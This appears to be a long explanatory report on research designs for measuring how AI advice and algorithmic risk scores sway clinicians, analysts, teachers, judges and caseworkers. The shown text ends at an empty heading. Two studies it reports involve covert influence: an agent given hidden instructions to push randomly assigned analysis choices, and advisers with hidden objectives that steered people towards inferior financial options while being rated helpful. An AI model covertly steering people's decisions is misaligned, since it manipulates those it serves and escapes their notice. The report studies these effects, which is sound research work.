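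The alternative, which Qazi and colleagues chose, is a control group that gets only correct AI output. Their 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. This half averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the control group. Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a score that gives points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against them, and sensible next steps.

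If the averages weight all six cases equally and scores didn't change on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about 23 points. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial measures how much AI errors lower the scores of people who already have the tool, which is the relevant comparison for an office that will keep its system whatever the study finds. It can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. Sánchez notes that it also doesn't show the course was useless, because no untrained physicians took part.

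### What to ask participants, and when

Most measures of over-reliance require people to answer before they see the AI's output, but committing to an answer first may change how they treat the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Pesapane and colleagues found hardly any difference. Their six radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first, and abandoned a correct first answer for it in 33.9% when it came second. Because the results are mixed, researchers should use the same order as the workplace. Vinas and colleagues report that the AI's recommendation usually comes first in medicine.

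Another option is to collect the unaided answers in a separate session. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this in the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their example of strong automation bias. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images unaided, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. The study used a working AI's own errors rather than planted ones. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the experts met the kind of mistakes that real systems make.

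An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true figure, because a common form of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. The AI made the experts more accurate on average, but in 38 of the 560 estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side of the threshold with the AI. Like any negative consultation rate, the 7% understates how readily people accepted the AI's errors. However, few people give exactly the same estimate twice, and some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold on a second reading without the AI. A control group that did the task twice without the AI would have shown how many.

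Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The countdown made no difference to how often experts followed the AI into error (19 of 280 estimates in each condition). In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 estimates in each condition and standard deviations of around 20 points, the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the AI in general. Across all assisted estimates, the average weight experts gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown.

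Researchers also have to decide which responses to record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors graded breast images and chose what to do for each patient while seeing misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. The grades alone would not have shown this. A study of caseworkers should likewise record both what they think of a claim and whether they open an investigation.

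### Recruiting, briefing and debriefing

Students and online volunteers are cheap to recruit, but their results may not carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Expertise probably protects people only when they can use it. Vinas and colleagues tested physicians on an invented disease, on which none of them could be an expert, and they did no better than earlier lay participants. An experiment on caseworkers therefore needs actual caseworkers and the kind of files they know how to read.

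Professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers. Vinas and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform, and relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. Rosbach and colleagues verified every participant's profession, but had only 28 participants.

The briefing participants get about the AI also affects the result. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a message stressing that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to absorb its biases. The briefing should therefore match what an employer would tell staff about the tool. Researchers can truthfully say that they are studying how people work with AI, and disclose the planted errors in the debriefing.

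Researchers should start the debriefing with an open question, such as what the participant noticed about the system, because many people will say they suspected something all along once they know about the planted errors. The researchers can then check whether the results hold without the participants who had guessed that errors were planted. After that, they should reveal every planted error and give the right answers, so that participants don't return to work with false beliefs about a disease or unwarranted distrust of the real tool. For the same reason, they should plant errors only in copies of closed files.

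### How many reviewers to recruit

Suppose that reviewers get 80% of the error cases right without the AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% with it. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance), and they want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real (80% power). The number of independent judgements they need in each arm is:

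*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81

The 0.7 is the average of the two accuracies, and the 0.3 is one minus that average. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power.

If each reviewer judges 12 error cases, it might seem that seven reviewers per arm would do. But a careless reviewer will miss several errors and a careful one very few, so 12 judgements by one person carry less information than 12 by different people. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

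Design effect = 1 + (error cases per reviewer − 1) × within-reviewer correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The researchers need about 260 judgements per arm, which means 22 reviewers per arm and 44 in total.

| Error cases per reviewer | Design effect | Reviewers per arm | Total cases per reviewer if the AI errs in 30% | If it errs in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
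| 3 | 1.4 | 38 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 27 | 20 | 120 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 22 | 40 | 240 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 19 | 80 | 480 |

Increasing the number of error cases per reviewer from 12 to 24 doubles each reviewer's work and saves three reviewers per arm. No number of error cases would reduce the required sample below 17 reviewers per arm. If a realistic error rate matters more than a small sample, it makes sense to recruit more reviewers and give each of them fewer errors.

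The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the correlation is 0.4, the researchers need 37 reviewers per arm. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% at the original correlation, they need about 79. Most experiments with professionals are too small to detect a 10-point fall, so there may be one even when the experiment finds no significant difference. Having the same reviewers work both with and without the AI usually reduces the number needed, because each person serves as their own comparison.

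The formula doesn't account for differences between cases. If everyone sees the same 12 errors, one especially deceptive case can distort the result, and recruiting more reviewers won't correct it. Researchers should also allow for losing participants. Vinas and colleagues excluded 15 of their first 120 physicians for failing attention checks.

### Applying the results to daily practice

An experiment with planted errors and a sound control group can establish that wrong AI outputs cause people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. It can't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose the error rate. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own figures, which came from a set of mammograms in which half of the patients had cancer.

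Unlike clinicians at work, participants in most of these experiments also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their participants took less care than usual, and point out that time pressure in a working laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI advice have used written cases. In that study, physicians got AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, which is closer to ordinary practice but harder to control.

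An AI tool can badly mislead people in an experiment and still help in practice. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and the rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was no higher with AI support. The Swedish readers may have been just as prone to follow a wrong output as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but they will have seen far fewer wrong outputs.

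An office can roughly estimate whether its AI system prevents more mistakes than it causes. If the AI is wrong in 5% of files and its errors lower reviewers' accuracy on those files by 20 points, it causes ten extra mistakes per 1,000 files. If correct outputs raise accuracy by two points on the other 950, they prevent 19. An experiment can provide both accuracy figures, but the AI's error rate has to come from the office's own records. The estimate also assumes that caseworkers check as carefully in their ordinary work as they do when researchers are watching.

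## Running experiments when there is no single right answer

Many of the outputs that reviewers check are judgement calls, so researchers can't plant errors in them. Suppose an AI system recommends that a benefits office spend its limited visiting time on claimants who have recently moved. A competent manager working without the AI might have picked claimants with irregular earnings instead. Neither choice is wrong, so measures that need a ground truth won't work. But a manager who follows the recommendation may have adopted the AI's preference without considering alternatives, and the office would want to know that.

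Researchers can measure an AI's influence on people's choices without judging whether those choices are right. In a randomised-lean experiment, they randomly select which option the AI favours and see whether people's choices follow. In a randomised-label experiment, they give everyone identical advice but randomly vary whether people are told that it came from an AI or from a person.

### Randomising what the AI favours

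In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned the leanings of Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another, and each worked with the agent for about an hour. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative had subsidised an advisory service that its members could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

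The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with the options for each:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms the estimate covers | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
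| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled and unenrolled farms, after allowing for other differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. On the first four decisions, participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time. (This is a share of decisions. The subheading of Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, wrongly makes it a share of participants.)

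An agent with no influence would score 50%, even if one option were far more popular than the other. Imagine that 70% of analysts prefer yield per hectare and ignore the agent completely. When the coin favours yield per hectare, 70% choose the favoured option. When it favours yield per operating cost, 30% do. The average is 50%. The difference between the two groups, or arms, measures the agent's influence:

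Influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

In the imaginary case, the influence is 70 − 70 = 0 points. If 95% chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it and 23% did when the agent favoured the alternative, the influence would be 72 points. The rate of following the agent would be the average of 95% and 77% (100 − 23), or 86%. These are the study's two headline figures, and with arms of equal size, either can be calculated from the other (2 × 86 − 100 = 72).

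A coin toss decided which lean each participant got, so the two groups differ only by chance in experience, taste and everything else. The researchers therefore needed neither a right answer nor an initial answer from each participant. The 86% overstates the agent's influence, because people would have chosen some of the favoured options anyway. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the lean determined 72% of the decisions. Another 14% would have matched it regardless, and the remaining 14% went against it.

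The design can't show which decisions fall into which group. Even if all 50 participants had ignored the agent, about three of them would have matched its lean on all four decisions by chance. An office could use this method to learn how much an AI system sways its staff as a whole, but not to pick out the caseworkers who defer too much.

### From small choices to the final recommendation

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself shifted participants' recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is only weak evidence that people kept control of the decision that mattered most, because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Each participant made only one recommendation, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is around 40 points or larger.

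The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis they label exploratory, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation from the leans on those decisions alone. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The gain is only about ten recommendations, so the analysis needs repeating with more people, but the mechanism is plausible. With a threshold of 3–4%, choosing a different measure of productivity can move an estimate across the threshold and so change the recommendation.

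In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed. Cases where participants had already taken a side were probably a minority, since in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken any position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 72-point effect presumably came from people who had no opinion yet.

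Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, where the first suggestion in a meeting influences the rest of the discussion. No participant in the experiment worked with a human colleague who argued for a randomly chosen side, so we can't attribute the 72 points to any special authority of AI.

### What participants said about their choices

When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright takes this to mean that they were passing off its analysis as their own, apparently without knowing it, but the evidence doesn't establish this. People asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they heard them, and they might do the same with a good argument learned from a colleague. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded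 or just went along with the agent.

Of the participants, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some may have been right, since the agent's direct effect was smallest on the recommendation. But none of the 50 suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned, although six guessed that the study was about AI's influence. Self-reports are as poor a guide here as trust questionnaires are elsewhere. An office that audited written justifications would find sensible arguments but usually couldn't tell where they came from.

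### Would an ordinary agent have the same effect?

The hidden instructions made the agent a stronger advocate than usual, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent without such instructions might sway people less, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

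The participants were also new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know a field well might keep their own choices more often. Within the sample, neither experience nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a difference.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results. That protection hardly matters for a 72-point effect on the most obvious outcome, but it does matter for a borderline result like the 17-point one.

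The cooperative would not necessarily have been better off without the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips decided what each agent favoured but not who had one, so this comparison was not randomised. Still, the gap is large, and if an office removed its AI tool to protect its staff's independence, they might make more mistakes.

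How people use the agent also matters. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they completed less of the test. The two findings are compatible because an agent can prevent errors on average even if delegating too much to it brings some of them back.

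### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible lean?

Following an AI's advice is plainly an error when the option it favours is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be inferior. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, yet most participants still called those advisers helpful. The researchers could say that people had been led into error because they had designed one option to be best.

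Every option in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues was defensible, so following the agent was not over-reliance. It also wasn't automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because no evidence contradicted the agent. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms may reasonably take the agent's suggestion and spend the time on something else.

The analyst's preference may be no better grounded than the agent's. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many research teams estimated whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' results differed in large part because teams with different prior beliefs about immigration chose different methods. Giving two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates (from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations). On that evidence, deferring to an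 agent could even replace an analyst's partisan preference with the agent's own preference.

The stronger objection is that agreement between analysts is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same agent. If ten people with different habits analyse the same data and agree, their agreement is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one person's habits. If all ten follow an agent that nearly always makes the same choices, their agreement adds very little, and nobody could tell this from reading the ten reports. Similarly, a reviewer who signs off on the agent's usual choice because it is defensible can still do the job of catching errors, but has not given a second opinion.

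### Randomising the label on identical advice

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work that already had a score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. According to Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. It describes a piece of work with four of its five parts marked correct, which added up to a score of eight, but the score shown was five.

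The score was deliberately wrong. The teachers could revise it, and the researchers measured how far the revised mark remained from the right one. Grading is often a matter of judgement, but the comparison between labels doesn't depend on the score being wrong. It would work just as well for an essay mark on which examiners could reasonably differ.

Teachers corrected lenient scores at similar rates whichever label they saw. They corrected harsh scores less often when the label said AI, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that this widened the remaining gap between the teachers' marks and the correct ones by 22%. The figure is relative, so if teachers who saw the human label left the mark one point too low on average, those who saw the AI label would have left it 1.22 points too low. Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. That would fit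 the results, but the experiment varied only the label and the direction of the error, so it didn't test what teachers took strictness to mean.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers said they distrusted AI but let its harsh errors stand. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

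### Why a label effect is not over-reliance

A label effect is the difference between how people treat advice from an AI and how they treat the same advice from a person. Over-reliance involves no such comparison with a person. Three invented offices show how far apart the two can be:

| Share of cases decided wrongly | No advice | Wrong advice, human label | Same advice, AI label | Label effect | Increase due to AI advice |
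|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Bristol | 20% | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Cardiff | 20% | 60% | 45% | −15 points | 25 points |

Staff in Leeds treat the AI exactly as they would an expert colleague, so a label experiment there would find no effect, even though the AI does more damage than in either of the other offices. Staff in Cardiff are warier of the AI than of each other, but it still misleads them often. This harm is visible only in the "no advice" column, so a label experiment needs a group that gets no advice if it is to measure over-reliance as well. For judgement calls, researchers can randomise both which way the advice leans and whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. If the lean moved people by 72 points under an AI label and 60 under a human one, the label effect would be 12 points.

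Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on advice in the public sector. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias. The result held among members of the public in the first two experiments and among 1,345 civil servants in the third. This is good evidence that participants didn't defer more to algorithms than to human experts in this task. It doesn't show that they gave the contradictory evidence enough weight, because they could have relied too much on both kinds of prediction.

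Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. Comparing only those two labels would not have revealed this pattern. The average rate of following advice would not have revealed it either, since a reviewer can follow the right number of recommendations overall and still be sceptical only of those about one group of people.

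The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be true, but the third experiment changed both the kind of participant and the timing, so civil servants might have behaved the same way before the scandal.

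Reviewers can also favour outputs that confirm their own hunches. In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, *‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation that strikes them as odd, but they are just as likely to reject a sound one that would have corrected a prejudice.

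## Testing whether officials over-rely on risk scores

The Dutch officers were using a mock system, so nobody's liberty depended on their answers. Courts and child-protection agencies have used real risk scores for years, so researchers can also study decisions with consequences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that it does not suggest over-reliance. Judges often depart from risk scores, but it is much harder to find out how often they give up a sound view for a wrong recommendation.

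### How a score reaches an official

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the bail process in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judge gets a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both come from a points system that uses age, criminal record and the current case. A fixed rule converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release with regular check-ins, or detention. The report also includes facts that the points system leaves out, such as the defendant's address, and the judge makes the final decision.

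Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a similar tool when deciding whether to send an investigator after a report of possible child abuse or neglect, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records on the people involved to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the risk that a child will be the subject of another call or go into care. If the predicted risk of going into care is 18 or more, the worker sees a "mandatory" label, but can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

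### Why the outcome data are incomplete

A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Court records can't show how often a judge wrongly follows a recommendation to detain, because jailed defendants have no chance to miss court. Suppose a system recommends detention for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 40 of them anyway. Eight of the 40 miss court, so the other 32 look like good overrides. Over-reliance could only have happened among the 60 defendants the judge jailed. The judge may have followed anywhere from zero wrong recommendations, if none of the 60 would have come to court, to 60, if all of them would have.

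Jailed defendants may differ from released ones with the same score, because a judge may jail someone for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. It is therefore risky to assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. Testing the two extreme assumptions is safer, but the resulting range is too wide to be informative. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

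Officials may also have aims other than reducing risk. A sentencing judge considers what punishment the crime deserves, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender isn't necessarily a mistake about risk.

| Design | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | How advice changes people's predictions | Volunteers reading short case summaries behave like officials |
| Withholding the score at random | How seeing the score changes decisions and errors | The score affects outcomes only through the decision, and seeing it in some cases doesn't change how officials handle the rest |
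| Before-and-after comparison | The effect of introducing or changing a score | Nothing else relevant changed at the same time |
| Comparison just above and below a threshold | The effect of a recommendation on borderline cases | Nothing else changes at the threshold |
| Random assignment of cases to judges | Whether a judge's overrides improve on the algorithm | Lenient judges' cases show how jailed defendants would have behaved, and researchers know what judges are trying to achieve |
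| Faulty scores | Whether officials follow scores that are wrong | The faults are unrelated to anything else that affects the decision |

### Online experiments

Researchers can avoid gaps in outcome data by asking volunteers to predict what past defendants did after a judge released them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two such experiments from 2019. In Green and Chen's experiment, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they must have departed from the advice wrongly more often than rightly. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, advice changed only 7% of predictions.

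Like the negative consultation rate, the 7% figure looks low partly because it counts every case, including those where people already agreed with the advice. If participants had initially agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, 7% of all cases would be nearly a quarter of the cases where they disagreed. The figure also does not measure whether the changes were improvements.

Most participants in this kind of research are members of the public who read short summaries of the facts, whereas a judge also considers police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court.

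### Withholding the score at random

The first field trial of a risk score in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) published an early analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases to compare the judge's errors with and without the score.

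Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. But Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts show that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation at that rate without seeing it:

| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the system recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
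| Cash bail, where the system recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation's influence was therefore 5.6 percentage points. If it never led the judge to decide against it, it changed about one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it.

To find out whether those changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with the missing outcomes. Cash bail is needless if the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, and nobody can count such cases directly. But because assignment was random, about the same share of defendants in each group would have behaved. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, in which case their good behaviour is on record, or needless cash bail. It follows that:

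Change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)

Suppose that 560 of every 1,000 defendants get a signature bond and behave when the judge has no recommendation, and 580 do when the judge has one. The recommendation has then prevented 20 cases of needless cash bail, though nobody can identify the 20 defendants. The calculation would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

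Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in needless cash bail, in signature bonds followed by misconduct, or in the two combined. They also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, so the judge had good reason to be sceptical of this system.

The trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, and that judge handled both groups of cases. If the judge had learned to rate defendants the way the system does, the judge would have done so even when the score was missing, and the trial would have underestimated the system's influence.

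Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five child-protection workers meet each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would go into foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers. When the score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

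The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. This avoids the selective labels problem, because an injured child can appear in those records whether or not anyone investigated the family. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score was available, although the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers detected no change in repeat reports to the agency or in removals to foster care.

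Workers investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated, so the workers did not achieve this by following the score. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and on the latest allegation, which the algorithm did not use. The teams' notes give this explanation some support. An agency that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would have concluded that it had no effect.

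### Comparing decisions before and after a change

Most courts introduce a score for everyone at once, so researchers compare decisions before and after the change. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk assessments. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts often change other policies when they adopt a score.

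Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where the state had introduced a risk score to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version (2024), they add that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had other aims. Judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.

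The score's fading influence makes it unlikely that the judges were growing complacent, but it doesn't show that they relied on the score appropriately. They may have learned when to ignore it, or they may have gone back to old habits. The high override rates are also ambiguous, because a judge can accept that an offender is low-risk and still think the crime deserves prison.

A score and a recommendation can also have separate effects. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated these effects using a change in Kentucky. Bail judges there already knew each defendant's predicted risk. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a certain score, while the predictions stayed the same.

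Comparing defendants just below and just above that score should isolate the recommendation's effect, since their risks are nearly identical. However, other things also changed at the threshold. Albright therefore measured the gap between the two groups before June 2011 and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. For these borderline cases, the recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to decide against money bail. (A summary from the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, puts the increase at 30–40%.)

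The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better information can't explain the change. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a violent crime, because some of it would now fall on the legislature that had approved the policy. The study shows that a recommendation can change what judges do without giving them new information about risk, but it doesn't show that the additional lenient decisions were wrong.

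### Comparing judges who get similar cases

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, 12% misbehave under judges who release 80% of them, and 13% under judges who release 90%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate suggests that 14% would misbehave if the court followed the algorithm and released everyone with a low score.

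They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled just for releasing more people. The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm used much the same recorded information as their colleagues but made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. The less successful judges put too much weight on weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious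 violent offence while on release.

This is strong evidence of under-reliance, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance by the same judges. The comparison gives one overall result for each judge, so a judge who made many bad overrides could also have followed many wrong recommendations. The evidence also doesn't show that judges elsewhere should defer more. The algorithm beat most judges in this city, but the one in Dane County was harsher than the judge without being more accurate.

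Judges' reliance also varies with their circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Like the Kentucky result, this suggests that some judges follow recommendations to protect themselves.

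### Learning from faulty scores

Researchers could not ethically show workers wrong risk scores in live child-protection cases, but a technical fault can create the same conditions by accident. After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a glitch caused some inputs to appear as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores shown with the scores the tool should have produced, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

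Workers did well when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the "mandatory" label, whatever score they saw. This is good evidence that workers were avoiding omission errors.

The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were evidently more sceptical of the mistaken labels, but still followed most of them. To know how much harm these labels did, we would need to know what share of the same families workers would have investigated without them. That share could be well below 57%, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a label.

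The recalculated scores may also make the workers look more perceptive than they were. Some scores differed because the records changed later, for example when the agency identified a different person as the abuser. An investigation could have led to such a change and so raised the recalculated score after the worker had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the glitch did.

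Judges have followed faulty recommendations too. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied errors people made in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. According to Albright, errors in either direction affected the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. The recommendations came from sentencing guidelines, not an AI system, but following a miscalculated one is the same kind of commission error.

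### Do judges over-rely on risk scores?

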